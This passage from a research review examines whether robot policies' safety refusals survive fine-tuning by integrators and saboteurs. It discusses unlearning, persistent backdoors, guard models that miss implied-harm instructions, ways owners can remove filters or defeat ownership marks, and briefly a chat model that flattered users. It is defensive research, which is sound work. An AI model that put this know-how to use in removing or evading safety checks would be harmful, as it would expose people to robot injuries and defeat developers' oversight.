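If integrators always retrained the same parts of a policy, a developer could put the barrier in the other parts. The action head is a bad place for it because some recipes replace it. The backbone is more promising. Li, Yin and colleagues consider full fine-tuning too expensive for most deployments of VLAs with seven billion or more parameters, so many integrators will leave the stored backbone weights unchanged.

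Fine-tuning that needs few resources can still change what nearly the whole model computes. OpenVLA's training software, for example, can attach LoRA matrices to every linear layer.

Research on backdoors, behaviours that someone plants in a model and later triggers, gives a reason for optimism. The full title of *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors in VLAs that persist through downstream fine-tuning. If a planted behaviour can persist, a refusal might too, since an integrator's data are unlikely to contain the trigger or the hazardous instruction. But a saboteur's data would contain the hazardous instruction, so persistence through ordinary training is little evidence of resistance to an attack.

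The robotics work closest to a test of tamper resistance is about unlearning. In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) remove a chosen behaviour from OpenVLA or π0-FAST while trying to preserve the rest. Their examples include grasping a red cup when asked for a blue one and moving towards a person's hand. They divide the demonstrations into a forget set, a retain set and a boundary set of harmless cases that closely resemble the behaviour to be removed.

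VLA-Forget then looks for the layers to edit. In the image encoder and in the projector, which connects it to the language model, each layer $l$ gets the score

$$\phi(l) = \frac{\lVert g_l^f \rVert}{\lVert \theta_l \rVert + \varepsilon}\,\big(1 - \cos(g_l^f, g_l^r)\big)$$

where $g_l^f$ is the gradient on the behaviour to remove, $g_l^r$ is the gradient on the behaviour to keep, $\theta_l$ stands for the layer's weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A layer scores highly if it strongly affects the unwanted behaviour and the two gradients point in different directions. In the language model, which also produces OpenVLA's action tokens, the method compares only the sizes of the two gradients.

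The method edits the image encoder first, then the projector, and finally the upper layers of the language model, each time through LoRA matrices. It minimises

$$L_{\text{keep}} + w_1 L_{\text{vision}} - w_2 L_{\text{remove}} - w_3 L_{\text{differ}}$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each term counts. The first two terms preserve the actions on the retain set and the visual features on the retain and boundary sets. The minus signs make training raise the other two. $L_{\text{remove}}$ is the error in reproducing the unwanted action, and $L_{\text{differ}}$ is the distance between the new policy's predictions and the original's on the forget set. When the gradients of these terms conflict, the method removes the conflicting part before updating the weights.

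Ranjan and Polyzou tested OpenVLA on recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of real-robot data. After unlearning, the policy completed 78% of tasks and broke a safety rule in 5% of the runs meant to provoke a violation. NPO, the next-best method for task success, completed 74% of tasks and had violations in 8% of those runs. Simply training the policy to get the unwanted actions wrong also led to violations in 5% of them, but the policy completed only 40% of tasks. The tables do not show how OpenVLA performed before unlearning, but they do show that its accuracy in predicting the retained actions fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

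The paper also tested edits to individual parts of the policy.

| Part of OpenVLA edited | Task success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 65% | 12% |
| Projector | 75% | 15% |
| Language model | 74% | 8% |
| Projector and language model | 77% | 6% |
| All three | 78% | 5% |

Ranjan and Polyzou conclude that unwanted behaviour is spread across perception, language and action, so editing one part is often not enough. That would make it hard to place a barrier where adaptation never reaches. The evidence is modest, however. Leaving the image encoder unchanged worsens each measure by only one percentage point, and the paper reports that results typically vary by one to three points between runs. According to the captions, the results average five random seeds, but the appendix lists only one, with a note that the final paper should report five.

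VLA-Forget does not show that its unlearning resists tampering. Ranjan and Polyzou tested durability by storing the weights at lower precision, which raised the violation rate from 5% to 6% at eight bits and 8% at four. They did not fine-tune the policy again to see whether the unlearned behaviour returned. Unlearning took 60 steps on OpenVLA, so an integrator's 20,000-step fine-tuning run would be more than 300 times as long. Ranjan and Polyzou also acknowledge that the same method could remove a desirable safety constraint.

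The layer score may be the most useful part for developers of robot defences. Before building or attacking a defence, they could compute the score for a pair of twins, with the hazardous task as the behaviour to remove and the harmless one as the behaviour to keep. A cosine of 0.95 in some layer would make the second factor 0.05, while a cosine of 0.2 would make it 0.8. Low scores throughout the policy would suggest that these edits could not easily separate the two tasks.

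### Getting examples of harm

A simulated attack needs harmful demonstrations, and recording them on real robots could hurt someone. Chen and colleagues say that having people record safety examples is costly and potentially unsafe. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSHACKLES*, say that videos of robots injuring people are unethical to collect and hard to produce at scale.

They synthesised hazardous examples from the first frames of recordings in DROID, a public dataset of real robot recordings. One model described how to make the scene dangerous, another edited the image, and a third generated a video of what happens next. After manual review, they had 7,200 examples. Some show direct harm, in which the robot threatens a hand or a whole person. Others show indirect harm, in which an apparently harmless action leads to a fire, an electric shock, a water leak or a falling object.

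They trained a policy called WoG on 6,000 of the examples and as many safe DROID demonstrations. Its unsafe action rate on the 1,200 held-out hazardous examples fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. The test counts any predicted movement above a small threshold as unsafe, so a robot that froze in every scene would get a perfect score. The result therefore needs to be read alongside performance on safe tasks.

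The objection that developers can generate their own examples is largely right, but these examples suit refusal training better than attack simulation. Generated videos contain no motor commands, and Yin and colleagues set the action for each hazardous training example to no movement. Simulating an attack requires the motor commands that complete the harmful act. A physics simulator can supply these because it controls a virtual arm directly.

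Synthetic data might be a poor substitute for the data a saboteur would record. Li, Wang and colleagues weakened defences by using different examples of the same harmful content, and a simulated kitchen may differ from a real one more than those examples differed from each other. The scarcity of data is therefore a practical problem of coverage, which developers could reduce with more varied simulations.

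### Why selective blocking might still work

The case for selective blocking is that legitimate and harmful retraining tend to differ in their data and purpose. A factory integrator's recordings of a robot packing boxes contain no burning stoves or knives held out to children, but a saboteur's recordings usually would contain something of the sort. The integrator wants the robot to move a new arm accurately, while the saboteur wants it to start a task that it would otherwise refuse. If a policy's decision to act is separate from its control of movement, a developer could protect the decision and still let the movement be retrained.

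Results from language models give this idea some support, since models protected with RepNoise, SEAM and TAR could all still learn harmless material. The RepNoise result is the most useful because the harmless training used a learning rate at which the defence also blocked harmful training.

A robot developer could go further by adding simulated integrators with many different robot bodies to the defence's training. The policy would then already be trained to allow adaptation to an unfamiliar body when a real integrator wanted to use it with a new arm. Large robot developers already have data from many machines.

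There is a good case that harmful retraining can be told apart from legitimate retraining when the camera can see the hazard or the instruction names it. The case is weaker when a saboteur labels the demonstrations falsely, and even weaker when the harmful and legitimate tasks look alike, as when a robot hands different objects to a baby. It fails completely when the harm lies only in a purpose that does not appear in the data.

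The case for tamper-resistant safeguards is strongest when fine-tuning would remove refusals by accident. An honest integrator has no reason to disguise the data, search for a learning rate that breaks the defence, or rewrite the weights before training. A safeguard that is useless against a determined saboteur might therefore still preserve refusals during ordinary fine-tuning, if it lasts long enough.

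### An experiment that would settle it

As of December 2026, no published experiment appeared to have retrained a protected robot policy to see whether its safeguard survived. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 61 defences up to 15 August 2026 and found them concentrated on checking actions and monitoring robots as they run. For backdoors, they recommend testing whether a planted behaviour persists after further fine-tuning, and the same test would suit safeguards.

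A suitable experiment would start with one policy, such as π0, that has learned to refuse hazardous tasks. The researchers would add tamper resistance to one copy and leave the other unprotected, then fine-tune both copies for three simulated arms that were not used in pretraining or in building the defence.

For each arm, they would prepare one dataset of harmless tasks and one of their hazardous twins, with the same number of demonstrations in each. Every run would last 20,000 steps with the same batch size and learning rate, so a harmful run and its harmless counterpart would differ only in the content of the demonstrations. They would repeat each run with LoRA, with full fine-tuning, and with training limited to a new action head, using three random seeds.

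That makes 108 runs. At 32 examples per step, they would process about 69 million examples, nine times as many as the last round of training at Siemens. A well-funded laboratory could afford this.

The main measure would be HazardArena's commit rate. Let $h$ be the commit rate on hazardous tasks after harmful training and $s$ the commit rate on harmless tasks after harmless training, with subscripts $U$ and $P$ for the unprotected and protected copies. The selectivity of the defence is then

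$$S = (h_U - h_P) - (s_U - s_P)$$

The first bracket is the harm the defence prevents, and the second is the useful work it prevents. If the defence lowers $h$ from 60% to 20% and $s$ also falls by 40 percentage points, $S$ is zero and the defence has merely made the robot harder to train. If $s$ instead falls by only five points, $S$ is 35 points. Both brackets should appear beside $S$, because $S$ is also zero for a defence that does nothing.

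To measure $S$ to within five points, the researchers would need about 1,500 trials for each of the four rates. Simulation makes that many trials practical, and a smaller set on a physical arm, with harmless stand-ins for the hazards, could check the result.

Testing the copies after 500, 3,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps would show whether the barrier wears off before an integrator has finished retraining. Comparing the three choices of weights would show whether the barrier's location matters. The researchers should also report $S$ separately for twins that look different and twins that look alike, since an average could hide that a defence works only on obvious hazards.

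Equal settings make the comparison fair to the integrator but don't test the defence hard enough. After the main runs, the researchers should let an attacker choose new demonstrations, false labels, other learning rates and a longer training run. They should also attack copies already given harmless training.

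## Safeguards that do not depend on locking the weights

A developer who wants to publish a robot policy doesn't have to wait for tamper resistance to work. Other measures can limit the damage while leaving the weights open to change, including gentler fine-tuning, cleaner pretraining data, checks outside the policy, and control over who gets the weights. Their value depends on the threat. For example, an honest integrator will probably follow a fine-tuning recipe that preserves refusals if it has few drawbacks, but a saboteur has no reason to use it.

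### Fine-tuning that disturbs the backbone less

VLM2VLA, the method that Hancock and colleagues propose, rewrites robot data as text before training. Google's Gemini 2.5 model splits each recorded demonstration into steps. It labels each step with a subtask, a rough direction of movement, and a list of distances in ordinary numerals. The policy learns to write these three things in order:

$$p_\theta(a_i, m_i, l_i \mid o_i, L) = p_\theta(l_i \mid o_i, L)\; p_\theta(m_i \mid l_i, o_i)\; p_\theta(a_i \mid m_i, l_i, o_i)$$

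Here $L$ is the instruction, $o_i$ the camera image at step $i$, $l_i$ the subtask, $m_i$ the direction and $a_i$ the movement commands. Before any robot training, the backbone (Gemma-3-12B-IT) gives such text a much higher probability than it gives the arbitrary tokens that OpenVLA uses for actions. Training can therefore change the model less, and LoRA matrices are enough.

VLM2VLA kept more than 85% of its backbone's performance on image question-answering tests. Its score on one of them, MMMU, fell from 46.0 to 42.7. OpenVLA scored 26.3 on the same test, compared with 35.0 for its own backbone, and scored zero on most of the others. The retained knowledge also helped the robot. When told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, it succeeded in 60% of trials. A variant that used arbitrary action tokens kept about as much knowledge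 but succeeded in only 30%. LoRA therefore seems to explain most of the retention, while the text format helps the robot use what it retained.

This approach sacrifices speed and dexterity. One cycle of action generation took a median of 6.1 seconds, and the policy could move the gripper but not rotate it. Hancock and colleagues also trained it for only one type of robot. A policy like this could not have done the Siemens packaging task.

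RETAIN puts no such limits on the robot. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, fine-tune a policy in the usual way and then average its weights with the original ones:

$$\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the weights after it, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, merging undoes half of every change that fine-tuning made.

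The tests of RETAIN used a Franka arm, with about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and about 100 of putting plates in a rack. Ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded 70–80% of the time in the demonstrated setting, but only 30–50% of the time when the objects, positions or scene changed. In the changed settings, RETAIN reached nearly 80% on the whiteboard and more than 60% on the plates. It also did as well as the original policy on 44 other tasks. In simulation, merging only the language model's weights worked about as well as merging all of them. *Bring Back Language to Actions* also merges weights after robot training, but to restore a VLA's language abilities.

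Neither group's main experiments measured safety behaviour. Hancock and colleagues tested general knowledge and manipulation, and included reasoning about a safety risk only as an illustration. Yadav and colleagues tested the new task in familiar and unfamiliar settings, and the old tasks in general. A refusal might survive fine-tuning as an old skill does, but that is an inference. Even a refusal that survives in text might not stop the arm, as *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* showed with chat models.

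RETAIN was also tested under easier conditions than many integrators face. Its base policy already worked with the type of arm in the test, so both sets of averaged weights had a useful skill. On an unfamiliar arm, the original weights may have no working skill. In simulation, merged policies that stayed too close to the original had almost no success on the new task. An integrator with a new arm might need a value of $\alpha$ so high that merging restores very little.

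To check this, researchers could take the π0 that Chen and colleagues taught to refuse, fine-tune it on harmless tasks for a new arm, and measure its commit rate on hazardous tasks after merging at several values of $\alpha$. Merging requires no further training, so one fine-tuning run would be enough to test every value. RETAIN usually worked better when the fine-tuning data included some of the original training data, so adding refusal demonstrations to the integrator's dataset may also help.

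All of this helps only people who want to keep the safeguard. A saboteur can skip the merging step and train every weight.

### Leaving harmful material out of pretraining

The longest resistance to harmful fine-tuning reported for a language model of this kind comes from filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological weapons. The filter that needed the least computation discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A second version, used in the final phase of training, passed such documents to a small classifier, which restored many harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models lost no measurable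 general ability.

The attackers then fine-tuned the models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, using both LoRA and full training. The filtered models still had little of the restricted knowledge afterwards, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over defences added after pretraining. The same amount of training on Wikipedia text left the restricted knowledge unchanged in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of harmful text.

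Ten thousand steps is at the lower end of an integrator's run. There is no independent or published evidence that any other defence discussed so far lasts that long on a language model of this size without heavy damage to its abilities. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They place more hope in the cost of data. The research dataset they used for the attacks, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

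Filtering has limits even for text. A filtered model could still answer questions about the restricted subject if the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for propensities, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, whereas a propensity doesn't require particular facts.

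A robot's willingness to put a power bank on a stove is a propensity, separate from its ability to do so. Deleting every hazardous demonstration from the training data would not remove that ability, because harmless demonstrations teach the same motion.

Scarce data would also protect a robot policy less. Yadav and colleagues needed only about 50 demonstrations to teach an arm to wipe a whiteboard, which is less than an hour of remote control at a minute each. A saboteur could restore a simple missing skill for far less than $200,000.

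Filtering could still help with specialised material. A developer could leave weapon handling out of the robot data and weapon design out of the backbone's text. But the developer would have to keep general knowledge of hazards, since refusal depends on recognising them. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot help protect π0.5 or any other policy that people have already downloaded.

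### Checks between the instruction and the motors

A guard is a separate model that reads an instruction and blocks it if it seems harmful. Fine-tuning the policy doesn't change the guard, so an integrator cannot accidentally weaken it as they might weaken refusals trained into the policy. However, guards miss many harmful instructions.

Karne and Balaji also ran their kitchen instructions through three widely used text guards, each set to flag 1% of a large sample of harmless chat messages. The table shows the share of instructions flagged, and the results for human readers and for a simple classifier applied to π0.5's internal activations. The last column shows the share of implied-harm runs in which π0.5 completed the task and the monitor raised no alarm.

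| Monitor | Harmless reason | Harm implied | Harm stated | Harm announced | Implied harm, completed unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 6% | 33% | 92% | 87% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 94% | 95% |
| Classifier on π0.5's activations | 2% | 12% | 16% | 16% | 81% |
| Human readers | 10% | 82% | 96% | 100% | – |

The human results show that the implied requests were not simply ambiguous, although people also saw harm in 10% of the harmless ones. Recalibrating the guards on robot instructions helped only when they also flagged more harmless instructions. When they flagged 1–3% of harmless instructions, 50–90% of the implied-harm runs still got through. Bringing that below 50% usually meant flagging about 10% of harmless instructions. At that rate, a robot that receives 200 harmless instructions a day would stop about 20 times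 for no reason.

Karne and Balaji suggest that a robot guard may need to reason about what an action will cause, rather than how someone worded the request. Such reasoning takes time, and checks on a moving robot have strict time limits, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey of embodied-agent security. A judge that is also given the camera image, like the one Chen and colleagues tested, would still miss a purpose the user didn't state.

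A motion filter works further downstream and ignores meaning altogether. It replaces each command $a$ from the policy with the nearest permitted one:

$$a' = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}(s)} \lVert u - a \rVert^2$$

where $s$ is the robot's current state and $\mathcal{U}(s)$ the set of commands that the filter permits in that state. One possible rule lets the gripper approach a person no faster than $k$ times its distance from them. With $k$ set to 1 per second, the limit is 50 centimetres per second at a distance of half a metre and 5 centimetres per second at a distance of 5 centimetres. The gripper slows down as it gets closer and never strikes the person. It also can't massage their neck, so a care robot would need an exception, and the exception would apply to strangling too.

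Indirect evidence from *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that mild motion limits can leave a robot's performance almost unchanged, while others reduce it. The team smoothed and clipped π0.5's commands in simulation to see whether this would erase an ownership mark, but a motion filter might do the same things for safety. Smoothing left the success rate on a set of single-arm tasks near 95%, compared with 96% without it. Clipping, which caps the size of each command, reduced performance on a set of two-armed tasks. The experiment did not measure safety, and smoothing would not stop a robot from carrying a power bank to a stove.

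The robot's owner can remove any of these software checks. Casper and colleagues consider filters worth releasing alongside open models, but note that users can trivially disable them. A saboteur who trains the policy on falsely labelled demonstrations may not need to disable a text guard, because the instructions the guard reads will look harmless.

Limits built into the hardware are harder to remove. A weak motor cannot produce more force because someone has retrained the policy, and a mechanical stop still blocks a joint after an owner replaces all the software. Lower speeds make collisions much less dangerous, because the energy of a moving arm is

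$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

so a part with an effective mass of 4 kilograms carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. To undo such limits, an owner has to rebuild the machine, at least if the limits are physical and not settings in the motor's software.

Hardware limits on speed and force can't prevent harms that depend on context. A slow, weak arm can still turn on a stove, pour boiling water or hand a knife to a child. The limits also restrict legitimate work, since a factory arm has to be able to lift the factory's products. And the developer of an open policy usually doesn't build the robots that run it, so someone else decides whether to include the limits.

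### Keeping control of access

A developer can keep the weights private and fine-tune the policy for customers on its own servers, as Physical Intelligence now does for its newest models. According to Casper and colleagues, this lets the developer check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce rules and withdraw a faulty model. They cite OpenAI, which reverted an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after outside testers found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open model gpt-oss-120b in the same way.

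Hosting fine-tuning would be especially good at preventing the accidental loss of refusals. The developer could add refusal demonstrations to every customer's training run, merge the result with the original weights, and test the policy on hazardous tasks before the customer uses it. An honest integrator wouldn't need to know that fine-tuning can erode refusals.

Hosted fine-tuning would also remove many of a saboteur's options. The service can fix the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice of weights, so some defences that fail on open weights might be adequate there. But several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite removed safeguards through companies' own fine-tuning services. It would also be hard to catch someone who uploads ordinary-looking demonstrations and conceals their purpose.

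This protection would have drawbacks for integrators that nobody appears to have measured. Siemens would have had to send 2,535 recordings of its factory floor to another company. An integrator could no longer install a new action head or inspect the weights when training failed, unless the service allowed it. The robot would depend on the network and on the supplier's prices and survival as a business. If the policy sends one second of movement at a time, an interruption longer than that stops the arm. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe a compromise in which the supplier delivers a sealed package that runs on the customer's premises. This removes the dependence on the network but gives a determined customer physical possession of the machine that holds the weights.

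Casper and colleagues also discuss staged deployment, in which a developer first offers limited access and releases the weights only after watching how people use the model. The developer could learn which refusals the model tends to lose when integrators fine-tune it, but would no longer control the model after releasing the weights.

### Marks that show where a policy came from

An ownership mark is a hidden feature that lets a developer show that someone else's policy derives from its own. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) introduced GuardVLA, which hides a secret message in the training images. The changes are too subtle to affect the robot's work, but they leave a trace in the weights. To check a suspect policy, the developer temporarily replaces its projector and action head. The replacement projector brings out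 the trace, and the replacement head outputs the probability that the mark is present. The robot doesn't move during the check.

On OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter and π0.5, the average probability was above 99.7% for marked policies and below 1% for unmarked ones. The mark also survived later fine-tuning by someone else in the two cases that Sun and colleagues tested. One adapted a marked policy to a different set of simulated tasks, and the other retrained it with one camera view instead of two. The probability stayed near 100% throughout both. Three attempts to remove the mark failed, and each made the policy worse. The attempt aimed directly at the detection method cut task success from 96.8% to 86.6%.

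These tests all used one family of simulated tasks, so they don't show what happens when an integrator moves to a new arm. The paper's theoretical argument limits how far fine-tuning can move the weights:

$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta_w \rVert \le G \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t$$

where $\theta_w$ stands for the marked weights, $\theta_T$ for the weights after $T$ steps, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate at step $t$, and $G$ for the largest gradient. If the weights stay close enough, the mark remains detectable. For 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.00001, the sum is 0.2, but at 0.001 it is 20. Sun and colleagues accordingly claim persistence only for moderate fine-tuning that does not target the detector.

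In their June 2026 watermark paper, Liu, Liu and colleagues are more sceptical of marks that rely on a secret trigger, arguing that later fine-tuning, or training a new policy to imitate the marked one, can weaken the triggered behaviour. They make this argument while explaining their own approach and give no measurement there to support it. The argument also doesn't fully apply to GuardVLA, because they describe triggers that produce a telltale movement, whereas GuardVLA's main version reads the mark from inside the network. GuardVLA's experiments are better evidence for the kinds of fine-tuning they cover, but the concern remains reasonable for longer runs and new robots.

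Their alternative leaves the weights alone and marks the random noise from which the policy generates its movements. If $z$ is ordinary noise and $r$ is noise generated from a secret key, the policy starts from

$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\; z + \beta r$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the mark. The result has the same distribution as ordinary noise, so an observer without the key cannot detect the mark in it. The owner works backwards from the robot's recorded commands to estimate the noise, then compares the estimate with the key. With 16 recorded runs, this detected every marked policy in the paper's main tests at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. In one of the four combinations of policy and robot, however, the real rate for unmarked policies was 2.4%, which would matter if the developer wanted to accuse someone.

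The owner can give each customer a different key to identify whose copy is in use. But the method assumes that the customer cannot see the weights or change how the policy draws its noise. Anyone with an open policy can substitute ordinary noise, so this mark suits hosted services and sealed packages. GuardVLA suits open weights, but everyone who downloads the same file gets the same mark, so it could show which model a dangerous robot policy came from but not who retrained it. The check also requires access to the suspect policy's internals, which a saboteur has no reason to grant.

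A mark can therefore help investigators after harm occurs, and perhaps deter a company that has a reputation to lose, but it doesn't stop the policy from learning or performing a hazardous task. The table compares the options. Most of its judgements about robots are inferences, because none of this work measured whether a robot's refusals survived an integrator's retraining.

| Option | Accidental loss by an honest integrator | Harmful retraining by a determined attacker | Main cost |
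|---|---|---|---|
| VLM2VLA or RETAIN | May help; evidence covers knowledge and skills only | No protection | Slow, simple movements (VLM2VLA); choosing $\alpha$ (RETAIN) |
| Filtering pretraining data | Keeps specialised knowledge out; does not preserve refusals | Useful for rare knowledge, weak for common movements | Pretraining again |
| Guards and motion filters | Survive retraining but miss many harms | Owner can remove them | False alarms and restricted movement |
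| Hardware limits | Survive retraining; ignore context | Cap force and speed until someone rebuilds the robot | A less capable robot |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Strong, if the developer tests refusals each time | Substantial, except when the data look ordinary | Shared data and dependence on the supplier |
| Ownership marks | No protection | Help trace misuse but do not prevent it | Access needed for the check |
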